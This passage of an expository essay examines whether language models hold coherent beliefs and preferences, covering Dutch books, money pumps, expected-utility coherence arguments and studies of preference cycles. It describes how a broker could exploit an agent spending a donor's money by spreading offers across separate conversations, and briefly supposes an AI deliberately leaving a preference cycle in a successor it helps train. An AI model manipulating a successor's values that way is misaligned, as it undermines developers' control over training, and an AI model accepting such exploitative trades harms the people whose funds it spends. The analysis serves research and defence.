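One of the paper's examples concerns a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. At the model's odds, a bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges, and a third against the wide one, makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

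Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models 60 days of returns for each of 100 cases and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points in an average case. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

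Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. Context mattered more. Adding irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts less coherent, and the worst remarks multiplied the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

The profits are calculated from the models' answers; no bets were placed, and the models might have refused them. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models on a betting market often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% probability and then bets against it may escape a Dutch book built on the 70%, though a bettor who watched its actual bets might find another. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a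 way to check whether a stated probability could be the one the model used to make a decision. If knowing whether a patient is actually ill helps predict the model's diagnosis after allowing for its stated probability of illness, the model must have used information that the stated probability left out.

Dutch books can also be made over time, as a model changes its forecasts. Suppose it gives the clinic a 60% chance of approval today, but the forecasts it would give after each possible report from the council average 50%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that the largest share of initial wealth a bettor can take as a sure loss is D / (1 + D), where D is the distance between the two predictions. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9%. Pal and colleagues found average gaps of up to 30% between models' updated probabilities and the correct update of their earlier ones.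 That figure can't be put straight into the formula, because it compares each update with a calculated one.

### Money pumps calculated from purchases

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes testing models with theorems like de Finetti's, which state exactly when a set of answers fits some consistent objective. If a model's answers pass such a test, they will pass every other test of the same kind of rationality. For preferences, he uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases at different prices.

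Suppose the donor gives the model $100 to spend on medical kits and boxes of books in each of two months:

| | Price of a kit | Price of a box of books | Model buys | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $10 | $20 | 2 kits, 4 boxes | $80 |
| Month 2 | $20 | $10 | 4 kits, 2 boxes | $80 |

Each month, the model spends $100 on one combination when it could have bought the other for $80. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain these choices. A trader could buy each combination in the month when it costs $80 and sell it to the model in the month when the model pays $100, making $40 in total. Money pump indices measure this potential profit, but researchers calculate them without trading with the model.

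Another measure of the same inconsistency is based on how far each budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A fully consistent buyer scores 1, and the example scores 0.8. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on tasks involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. Those tasks offered only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for contradictions.

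*Dutch Books and Money Pumps* by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) comes closest to attacking a model directly. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they observed that Dutch books and money pumps could be constructed to exploit models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Constructing a money pump shows that a model's answers leave it open to a loss. Showing that the model would actually make the trades requires a further experiment in which its balance falls with each trade it accepts.

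### Who could exploit a chatbot

A broker trying to money-pump a chatbot could make all the offers in one conversation or spread them over several. No published study appears to have compared the two approaches, so any comparison has to be inferred mainly from how these systems work.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that someone who reasons well and prefers to be better off can be exploited in this way only if they decide on each offer separately. A person who considers all the offers together can compare the possible end results and reject any combination that guarantees a loss. This is fairly easy when the offers arrive at the same time, but harder when they arrive one by one, because the person has to stick to a plan.

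Within one conversation, a model has the information to consider the offers together. When the broker proposes the third swap, the transcript shows that the pledge began with the clinic and that the donor has already paid $20. A capable model could notice that paying another $10 would only return the pledge to the clinic. It might still accept because it compares only the two grants in front of it or gives in to a pushy broker. Even if it refuses, the donor will be $20 poorer, and Gustafsson describes money pumps that work even on an agent who knows every offer in advance.

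Andrews and Sarkar's experiment provides the nearest evidence. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one message instead of in 14 separate sessions, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Presenting the related questions together was enough to make its answers coherent. This doesn't show that its answers would stay coherent if the questions arrived over 14 turns, or that the same would happen with preferences.

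Separate conversations remove this protection. Unless the software supplies a shared record, each copy of the model receives only one offer and may have a good reason to accept it. The broker may not need a preference cycle. If a model will pay to move the pledge from the library to the clinic under one prompt, and pay to move it back under another, the broker can use two conversations to charge the donor twice and leave the pledge where it started.

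Random variation could also let a broker collect fees if refusals cost the broker nothing. Suppose a model picks the clinic over the library 73% of the time, and a $10 fee doesn't affect its choice. A broker who keeps opening new conversations would need about 3.7 attempts on average to move the pledge to the library and 1.4 to move it back, collecting $20 in about five conversations. In practice, a fee might deter a model that is close to indifferent, so the broker would have to find out whether the model would pay. With an open-weight model, the broker could try the trades on a private copy first.

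A chatbot that only gives advice has no money to lose. People who let a model spend from an account are at risk, because any losses remain after the conversation ends. The simplest protection is to keep a record of trades outside the conversation and show it to every copy of the model, or to have ordinary software block any trade that returns to an earlier position at a net loss. Either would stop the simple pumps described here without changing the model's preferences.

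### From portfolios and forecasts to grants

Good results with portfolios are weak evidence that a model will judge grants coherently. Each portfolio in these tests has two numerical attributes, and a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return explains most of the open-weight models' choices. There is no agreed formula for comparing vaccinations with borrowed books. The researchers warn that their results come from single-token answers in one controlled setting and may not hold in other areas or when models reason at length.

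The failures seem more likely to carry over to choices between grants. The order of the options decided 42% of choices between portfolios that a model valued about equally, and many choices between worthwhile grants will be just as close. Order also changed the results in most of Wasson and colleagues' comparisons of moral violations. The effect of an added option could be larger or smaller for grants. A third proposal is rarely worse in every respect, so it may also give the model a good reason to reconsider.

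Dutch books test beliefs about what will happen, so they apply less directly to value judgments. Andrews and Sarkar caution that stock forecasts provide no direct evidence about other subjects. But a choice between grants usually depends on forecasts too, such as whether the clinic will find a nurse or how many people will use the library. A donor who gets these probabilities in separate conversations may be weighing inconsistent figures, even if the model's values never change. Asking for all of them in one message is a simple precaution, though so far the evidence that it works comes from one model and one set of questions about stocks.

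## Whether advanced systems must become coherent

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what is rational, and some AI researchers use them to predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones would make it lose too much. "Coherent" here means satisfying all four conditions for expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. If the prediction is right, the donor can expect preference cycles to disappear as models improve.

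Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks it into premises, roughly as follows:

1. If an agent violates any of the four conditions, a trader can lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, because developers will put enormous effort into making them competent.
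3. Advanced AI systems will therefore satisfy all four conditions.
4. Any agent that satisfies the conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. A system could act this way without ever calculating a utility.

### Yudkowsky's case

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky begins with a preference cycle among pizza toppings, but his best examples don't need a trader to exploit the inconsistency. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and a list of ways to save lives. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. Suppose Robert cares only about how many people he saves. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have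 saved two more people and spent $900,000 less by doing the reverse. Provided each purchase is small compared with his budget, ruling out every improvement of this kind requires him to buy whatever saves lives below a certain price per life and refuse whatever costs more. His choices will then fit a single price on life, even though he may find it offensive to set one.

The argument still works if Robert cares more about some lives than others. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than where she started however she values oranges, as long as she wants apples. An administrator who trades children's lives against old people's lives at inconsistent rates will lose lives in the same way. Any system with a limited budget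 faces this problem, so it is a stronger reason to expect coherence than the threat of a cunning broker.

Yudkowsky's argument for independence adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one with a coin toss added, so that the chooser gets nothing if the coin lands heads. Suppose a switch selects the prize and starts at "$1 million". Before the toss, the chooser pays a penny to move it to the 90% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, the chooser now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the chooser would have saved money by leaving the switch alone. But someone who looked ahead would expect to pay the second penny and would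 refuse to pay the first, so this version works only on a short-sighted chooser.

Yudkowsky uses his examples to show why many separate theorems point to expected utility, not to prove that they do. He thinks no rival theory can match this support. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful system will look coherent to people if they can't see it going in circles, even if it makes mistakes too subtle for them to notice. He concludes that expected utility is, at least approximately, the best default guess about such a system. This conclusion is more cautious than the numbered argument.

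### What the theorems prove

The entry *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, distinguishes two kinds of result. One kind would show that an agent whose choices fit no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another available strategy. The other kind, representation theorems, shows that if an agent's choices or beliefs meet certain conditions, a mathematical structure such as a utility function can describe them.

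The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that writers on AI safety cite representation theorems as if these showed that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He reviewed the theorems they usually cite and found none that shows this.

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it doesn't support the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four conditions if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility | It doesn't involve trades or losses |
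| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't involve trades or losses |
| Dutch book | A bettor can guarantee a profit if and only if the agent's probabilities break the rules of probability | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, and doesn't involve losses |
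| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility. But it assumes transitivity, so it can't show that an agent with a preference cycle will lose anything.

Money pumps do involve losses, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for transitivity, independence and continuity. If the money pump for completeness fails, those later arguments lose a premise. The upfront pump against a preference cycle still works, because the agent in it has a strict preference at every step.

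### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the donor lets an AI agent manage the pledge, and the agent has no preference between the clinic and the library. It might be indifferent, or it might be unable to rank them. To find out, the donor can make one option slightly worse, for example by cutting the clinic's grant by $500. An indifferent agent would then prefer the library. If the agent still has no preference, its preferences have a gap, so they are incomplete.

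Now there are three options: the clinic, the clinic with $500 less, and the library. The agent prefers the clinic to the clinic with $500 less, but can't rank the library against either. It starts with the clinic, and a broker makes two offers:

```
Offer 1: swap the clinic for the library?
 ├─ Refuse: clinic
 └─ Accept
     Offer 2: swap the library for the clinic with $500 less?
      ├─ Refuse: library
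      └─ Accept: clinic with $500 less
```

The agent has no objection to either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with the clinic and $500 less, though it could have kept the full grant by refusing the first offer.

Thornley replies that nothing forces the agent to accept both offers. In the upfront pump, an agent with a preference cycle can escape only by acting against one of its preferences. Here it can refuse the second offer without acting against any of them, since it doesn't prefer the reduced clinic to the library. He proposes a general rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule will refuse the reduced clinic grant and keep the library, because it has already turned down the full grant.

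The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B only if B is worse than A. Choosing C instead would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A when both remaining options were worse.

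Gustafsson could object that the rule makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available, just as resolute choice does. That may make the rule irrational, but it gives us little reason to predict that an AI system won't follow it. The rule would be hard to follow across separate conversations, though, because copies of a language model usually can't see what the others turned down.

### Would the gaps disappear anyway?

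Sami Petersen (2023) formalizes the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, tells an agent to consider the plans that are still acceptable and pick any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the example, accepting both offers was always worse than refusing the first, so an agent that has reached the second offer keeps the library. Petersen proves that an agent which follows the rule and reasons backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. He assumes only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity.

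An agent that keeps refusing options because of past choices might eventually behave as if it could rank everything. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it has limits. Suppose the agent can rank all versions of the clinic against each other, and all versions of the library, but can't rank any clinic against any library. However many unexpected offers arrive, it remains free to choose either the best clinic or the best library. (His proof of this assumes that comparisons are transitive and leaves out chance events.)

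When the agent knows its options from the start, his argument is less formal. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally have chosen the water. A reader objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because after picking a plan, the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. That seems right for any one run. Over many runs, though, the agent may sometimes fund the clinic and other times the library, and no single ranking would explain both choices. Such a reversal between two of a donor's conversations would not be a mistake.

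John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in. They treat the agent as two people sharing a pizza, either of whom can veto a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both would do better under a contract that completes their joint preferences by having each give up his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they would have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

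The example depends on how the pair trade. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza, whereas Petersen's agent can accept anchovy if it knows it can exchange that for pepperoni later. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their traders are oddly inconsistent, since the traders ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. They suggest that a designer or a training process could do the planning instead. If so, gaps that reduce an AI system's reward might disappear during training even if the system never decided to remove them.

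### When the offers come as a surprise

Thornley originally assumed that the agent knows every offer in advance, because otherwise its losses could be due to ignorance rather than its preferences. He is now less sure that this assumption suits predictions about advanced AI. Dropping it strengthens the case for transitivity.

Suppose the agent prefers the clinic to the library and the library to the park, but can't rank the clinic against the park. Its preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle. Offered the clinic or the park, it happens to take the park. The broker then lets it swap the park for the library for a penny, and the library for the clinic for another penny. It now has the clinic it could have had at the start, and is two cents poorer. If it had foreseen these offers, it would have avoided the loss by taking the clinic immediately.

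Thornley's rule offers less protection here. The library is worse than the clinic, which the agent has turned down, so under the rule it must keep the park. But the agent prefers the library to the park, so following the rule would mean acting against a preference. Thornley concludes that we may have reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences, though he thinks other considerations count against this. Surprise doesn't strengthen the case for completeness in the same way, because in the pump with the reduced clinic grant, the agent can avoid the loss as long as it remembers what it has refused.

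His main doubts have been about completeness. His 2024 theorem on when agents resist being shut down assumes both transitivity and backward induction, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. He has also proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer.

### Why avoiding every loss may not be worth the cost

Bales thinks the argument fails even if Thornley is wrong about completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work as a prediction about behaviour, but doesn't argue the point. His objection to the first premise concerns continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether 10%, 0.01% or smaller. That may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent always gets some reduction in risk for its penny.

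He also doubts that advanced systems will avoid every loss of this kind. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet's cycle. This shows that an exploitable procedure can survive competition. But board members need to share power, which gives them a reason to vote that a single AI system lacks.

His argument that full coherence may not be worth the effort is stronger. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and most real exploitation doesn't depend on incoherent preferences. Fraudsters lie, investors use better information, and governments make threats. Satisfying the four conditions does not protect an agent against any of these, so developers might do better to improve its knowledge of finance than to remove its last preference cycle. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent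 distinguishes among very many possible situations.

An AI system that helped to train its successor might even have a reason to leave a cycle in the successor's preferences. Suppose the original system has the usual cycle among the three grants, and its successor has a transitive ranking that puts the clinic above the park. The successor would pay to move money from the park to the clinic. The original system prefers the park to the clinic, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for a worse result.

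Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He doesn't say how close they will get.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if advanced systems did maximise expected utility, that fact might be no help in predicting what they would do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, or complete sequences of events. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. Under this function, a donor who pays $30 for three swaps and ends up with the original pledge is maximising utility, because "the clinic, after three paid swaps" ranks above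 "the clinic, with no swaps".

The function is contrived, but people do care about how they reach an outcome. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace mentions travellers who pay an airline and end up back at home. They don't think the airline has money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip.

This is the problem of individuation again, applied to an agent's whole life. Shah uses it to show that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, such as working steadily towards a future result. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that this reasoning is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace argues that coherence arguments still describe a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

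Shah himself worries that powerful AI systems will pursue goals, but he argues that this prediction needs a further premise about what those systems will care about. Bales agrees, and suggests looking for that premise in current training methods or in reasons to expect simple utility functions. If a system cares only about which grant receives the money and how much is left, paying to go in a circle counts as a loss again. But much of the support for the prediction then comes from this assumption instead of the theorems.

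### Training pressure and exploitation

The argument is most convincing against strict preference cycles among outcomes, because an agent with one may lose money even if it knows every offer in advance. It gives some support to transitivity in general, since agents that can't foresee their options may lose money by violating it. The case for independence is weaker because Gustafsson's version assumes completeness, which an agent may be able to violate safely by remembering what it has refused. Continuity has the least support, because no known money pump guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it.

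How far this argument applies to a language model depends on the model's training. A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, whereas reinforcement learning discourages whatever earns a low reward. That includes going in circles when doing so wastes something that affects the reward. A programming agent that keeps switching between two designs may run out of time before its code passes the tests, so training will discourage the switching even though no broker is exploiting it. For the same reason, some defenders of the argument reply to Shah that training on outcomes would remove any preference for circular histories.

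But that pressure is missing when developers train a model on separate comparisons and its reward never depends on their combined result. If the raters have Condorcet's three rankings, for instance, the model can give cyclic answers without losing any reward. Bales notes that a system is most likely to resemble an expected utility maximiser in situations similar to its training. A model trained mainly on long programming tasks might therefore avoid cyclic preferences when it manages a software project but still have them when a donor asks about grants.

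## Whether coherence has grown with capability

If incoherence disadvantages an AI system enough for training to remove it, preference cycles should become rarer as models improve. Researchers have tested this mainly by looking for cycles, so "coherence" here means transitivity unless stated otherwise. Two studies found fewer cycles in more capable models. A third found that larger models were not reliably more coherent than smaller ones, and that letting a model reason affected coherence more than its size did.

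### Fewer cycles in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between two outcomes, labelled "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In most experiments, the researchers sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers into a single choice probability for each pair.

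Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with random pairs, then favoured pairs that looked close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. They fitted a Thurstone model to the answers and checked how well it predicted comparisons they had held back.

Five of the models were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18 were open-weight, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Models with higher scores chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The researchers also computed the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly sampled outcomes would form a cycle. It fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips.

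The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. For example, a model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average of its utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In such cases, the gap between the two had a correlation of −0.68 with the models' MMLU scores.

A model's cycle rate can fall without its underlying ranking becoming more orderly. A model that follows a ranking 70% of the time on every pair produces cycles in 21% of sets of three, but at 99% the rate drops to about 1%. Since the larger models were more decisive, some of the trend may be a decline in random variation. The low rate in the largest models is still impressive, because it means that both noise and cycles are rare in a typical set of three. But many sets drawn from such a varied list have an obvious order. Even a 1% rate would mean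 about 207,000 cycles among the 20.7 million possible sets, probably concentrated among outcomes that are hard for the model to compare, as the donor's grants may be.

Position bias could have a similar effect. If a model always answers "A", combining the two orders gives a choice probability of 50% on every pair, which makes cycles as common as with coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models answer this way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. They found that utilities fitted to the combined answers predicted held-out choices much better. This is good evidence that position matters most when a preference is weak, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent, because a bias towards "A" that only a strong preference can overcome would produce the same pattern.

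### Choices that the models had to carry out

A model can say which outcome is better without having to act on its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began the work.

One set of tasks had 200 questions in ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora and included relationship advice, troubleshooting and ethical judgments. The researchers created the tenth by asking models to write about anything they liked, then writing questions that would prompt similar essays. Each model compared 900 pairs of questions. The other set had 180 occupational tasks from nine industries, taken from the GDPval benchmark, and made 720 pairs.

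The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Quora questions, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounted for a little under half of the variation between models. Six other indicators, including release date, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82.

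These cycle rates come from the observed choices, with task order randomised and no correction for position bias. Some of the biases were enormous. On the occupational tasks, when Llama 3.3 70B otherwise valued two tasks equally, its odds of picking the first one listed were 257 times its odds of picking the second. When the order is random, a model with a bias this strong chooses between tasks almost at random.

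To see how much this mattered, the researchers excluded every model whose bias would make it choose one position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive tasks. On the Quora questions, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60 across 14 models. On the occupational tasks, it was −0.25 across the remaining 13, which is not statistically significant. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for Quora questions.

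Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent values. Those results are a reasonable measure of how often a donor who asks three questions will get a cycle. They are less convincing as evidence of what a model values, because a cycle that depends on the order of the options reveals little about how the model compares the tasks themselves.

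The study can't fully separate an effect of general capability from an effect of reasoning before choosing. The six models with the lowest capability scores all answered without reasoning, while the six with the highest scores all reasoned or could choose to. Models that reasoned had much smaller position biases, averaging 101 points on the study's rating scale for occupational tasks, compared with 417 for models that did not.

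As in the earlier study, the more capable models also had stronger preferences, which makes chance cycles rarer. Nearly every model liked the questions based on free writing best, often by a wide margin, and all 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments. When preferences are this lopsided, many sets of three are easy to order. The donor is asking for the kind of judgment these models preferred not to give, and the overall cycle rate doesn't show how consistently they would rank several such requests.

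### Improving one option at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether a model's preferences still make sense when one option gets better. Suppose a model prefers the clinic to the library. The donor then finds a builder who can add a second treatment room at no extra cost, and the model prefers this improved clinic to the original. If it nevertheless prefers the library to the improved clinic, its preferences form a cycle:

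improved clinic ≻ clinic ≻ library ≻ improved clinic

For *Incoherent Values?*, researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. One ladder starts with a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. The middle step is a person being happy for ten minutes, and the top step is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

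GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was better than the one below, and the researchers kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed three such checks. When the tested models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the one intended to be better 97.3% of the time on average.

The main test compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. For each comparison, the researchers asked the model 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose the step on the ladder. Seven of these win rates form a curve, and each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls as the ladder gets better:

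p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

GLM-4.5 Hybrid failed on happiness and the alligator. It chose the middle step less often than the slightly worse step below it, and the top step less often than the step before it.

The table gives the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend, which the researchers measured separately.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
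|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate of every model. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than either of the larger models did without it. Larger models did not consistently do better, since Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. GLM-4.5 Hybrid is an exception, since reasoning lowered its pass rate by almost nine points.

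### What the ladder test counts as a failure

A flat curve passes the test. If a model prefers the library to every version of the clinic, the clinic's win rate is 0 at each step, and the model's preferences are transitive. But a model that always picks the first option would also score 100%, because combining the two orders gives a win rate of 50% at every step, even though its choices don't depend on the outcomes.

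With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Opus could clearly distinguish the improvements, since it picked the better step 98.2% of the time when it compared two steps directly. It probably ranked many of the fixed alternatives so far above or below the steps on the ladder that no improvement could change its choice. Such choices aren't incoherent, but they make the test easier to pass.

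Reasoning made significant trends less common in all six models, so some of the improvement in pass rates may come from flatter curves, but this can't explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning, at least 35% of Nano's curves must have both passed and had a significant trend, which is more than the 25.3% that passed in total without reasoning. For Mini and the full GPT-5.4, curves without a significant trend could account for the whole gain, based on the published percentages.

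The test is too strict in another way. Suppose a model picks the clinic over the library 95% of the time and the improved clinic over the library 90% of the time. The curve fails the test, although the model usually prefers both clinics to the library and has no cycle in its majority choices. The drop violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it would violate weak stochastic transitivity only if the rate fell below 50%. The share of failed curves is therefore higher than the share that contain a cycle.

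Small drops can also occur by chance. If the true probabilities at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 60%, the 60% step will win fewer of its 20 trials than the 50% step about 21% of the time, and a curve has six pairs of neighbouring steps where a drop could occur.

The researchers reduced this kind of chance by running every trial at a temperature of 0. But at that temperature, a model that favours the clinic over the library by 51% to 49% will pick the clinic every time, and a trivial change of wording can make it pick the library every time instead. The researchers take win rates near 0 and 1 as a sign that the models commit decisively to each choice, but near-ties would produce the same rates. Ten identical answers also provide little more evidence than one, so treating them as separate trials makes a trend look more certain than it is.

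*Incoherent Values?* includes further measures that address some of these problems. On average, the closest curve without a change of direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates, so most failures were small departures from a general trend. The researchers also found that a step's position on its ladder significantly helped to predict held-out choices for 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder, which confirms that the models were responding to the improvements. Neither result shows how many of the drops would be statistically significant in a fair test. The paper defines two measures for that purpose, one based on simulated repetitions and one on confidence intervals, but its tables don't include results for either.

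Failures were most common on ladders about personal freedom and religion. With reasoning on, models passed 39% of the curves for personal freedom and 43% for religion, compared with 89% for life and species. The researchers argue that noise would have affected all subjects equally, so the failures must reflect real disagreements in the training data. This doesn't follow, because noise changes more answers when the options are close in value. The comparison also rests on only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

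The ladder results are good evidence that models which look transitive on a fixed list of outcomes can still respond inconsistently to small improvements. They are weaker evidence about how often models have preference cycles.

### Why the studies disagree

The pass rates and the cycle rates are closer than they look. A curve with seven steps and one fixed alternative has 21 sets in which the model compares two steps with each other and with the alternative. If each set had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 81% of curves would be free of cycles, which is close to the pass rate for Opus 4.6. The sets are not independent, but a model could plausibly have a cycle rate below 1% in one study and fail a fifth of its curves in the other.

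The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to rank. Kayaks and asteroids are easy to rank, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are harder because they are similar by design. Investment portfolios are easier to compare because they have numerical returns and risks, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models rarely formed cycles among them. In an easy domain, most models may already do so well that greater capability would improve their results very little.

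The studies also compared models by different standards. Mazeika and colleagues used exam scores across several generations of models, down to one with half a billion parameters. Their weakest models may have struggled to understand the question. The ladder study's main conclusion about size is based on three models released together, all of which could follow the instructions. Coherence could improve greatly between a very weak model and a competent one, then level off.

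Size is an especially poor guide to capability when developers train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). The small model may inherit judgments that it could not have learned from ordinary text alone. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may also make preferences more coherent, which would explain why GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model. They did not test this, and three models are too few to separate the effect of distillation from other differences in training.

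Other comparisons in the ladder study also count against a simple trend. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the lowest score on the index that Wang and colleagues used, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning. GPT-5.4, which shares the highest score, passed on 58.6% with reasoning.

All three studies asked each question in a fresh context, but their prompts differed. Asking a model to name the better state of the world may bring out different preferences from asking it to choose a task and then do it. A model could become more consistent under one kind of prompt but not under the other or across the two.

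More capable models have produced fewer preference cycles in broad collections of choices, partly because they answer less randomly and are less affected by the order of the options. It is not clear that their rankings have also become more coherent when two options are close in value.

### When models make inconsistent mistakes

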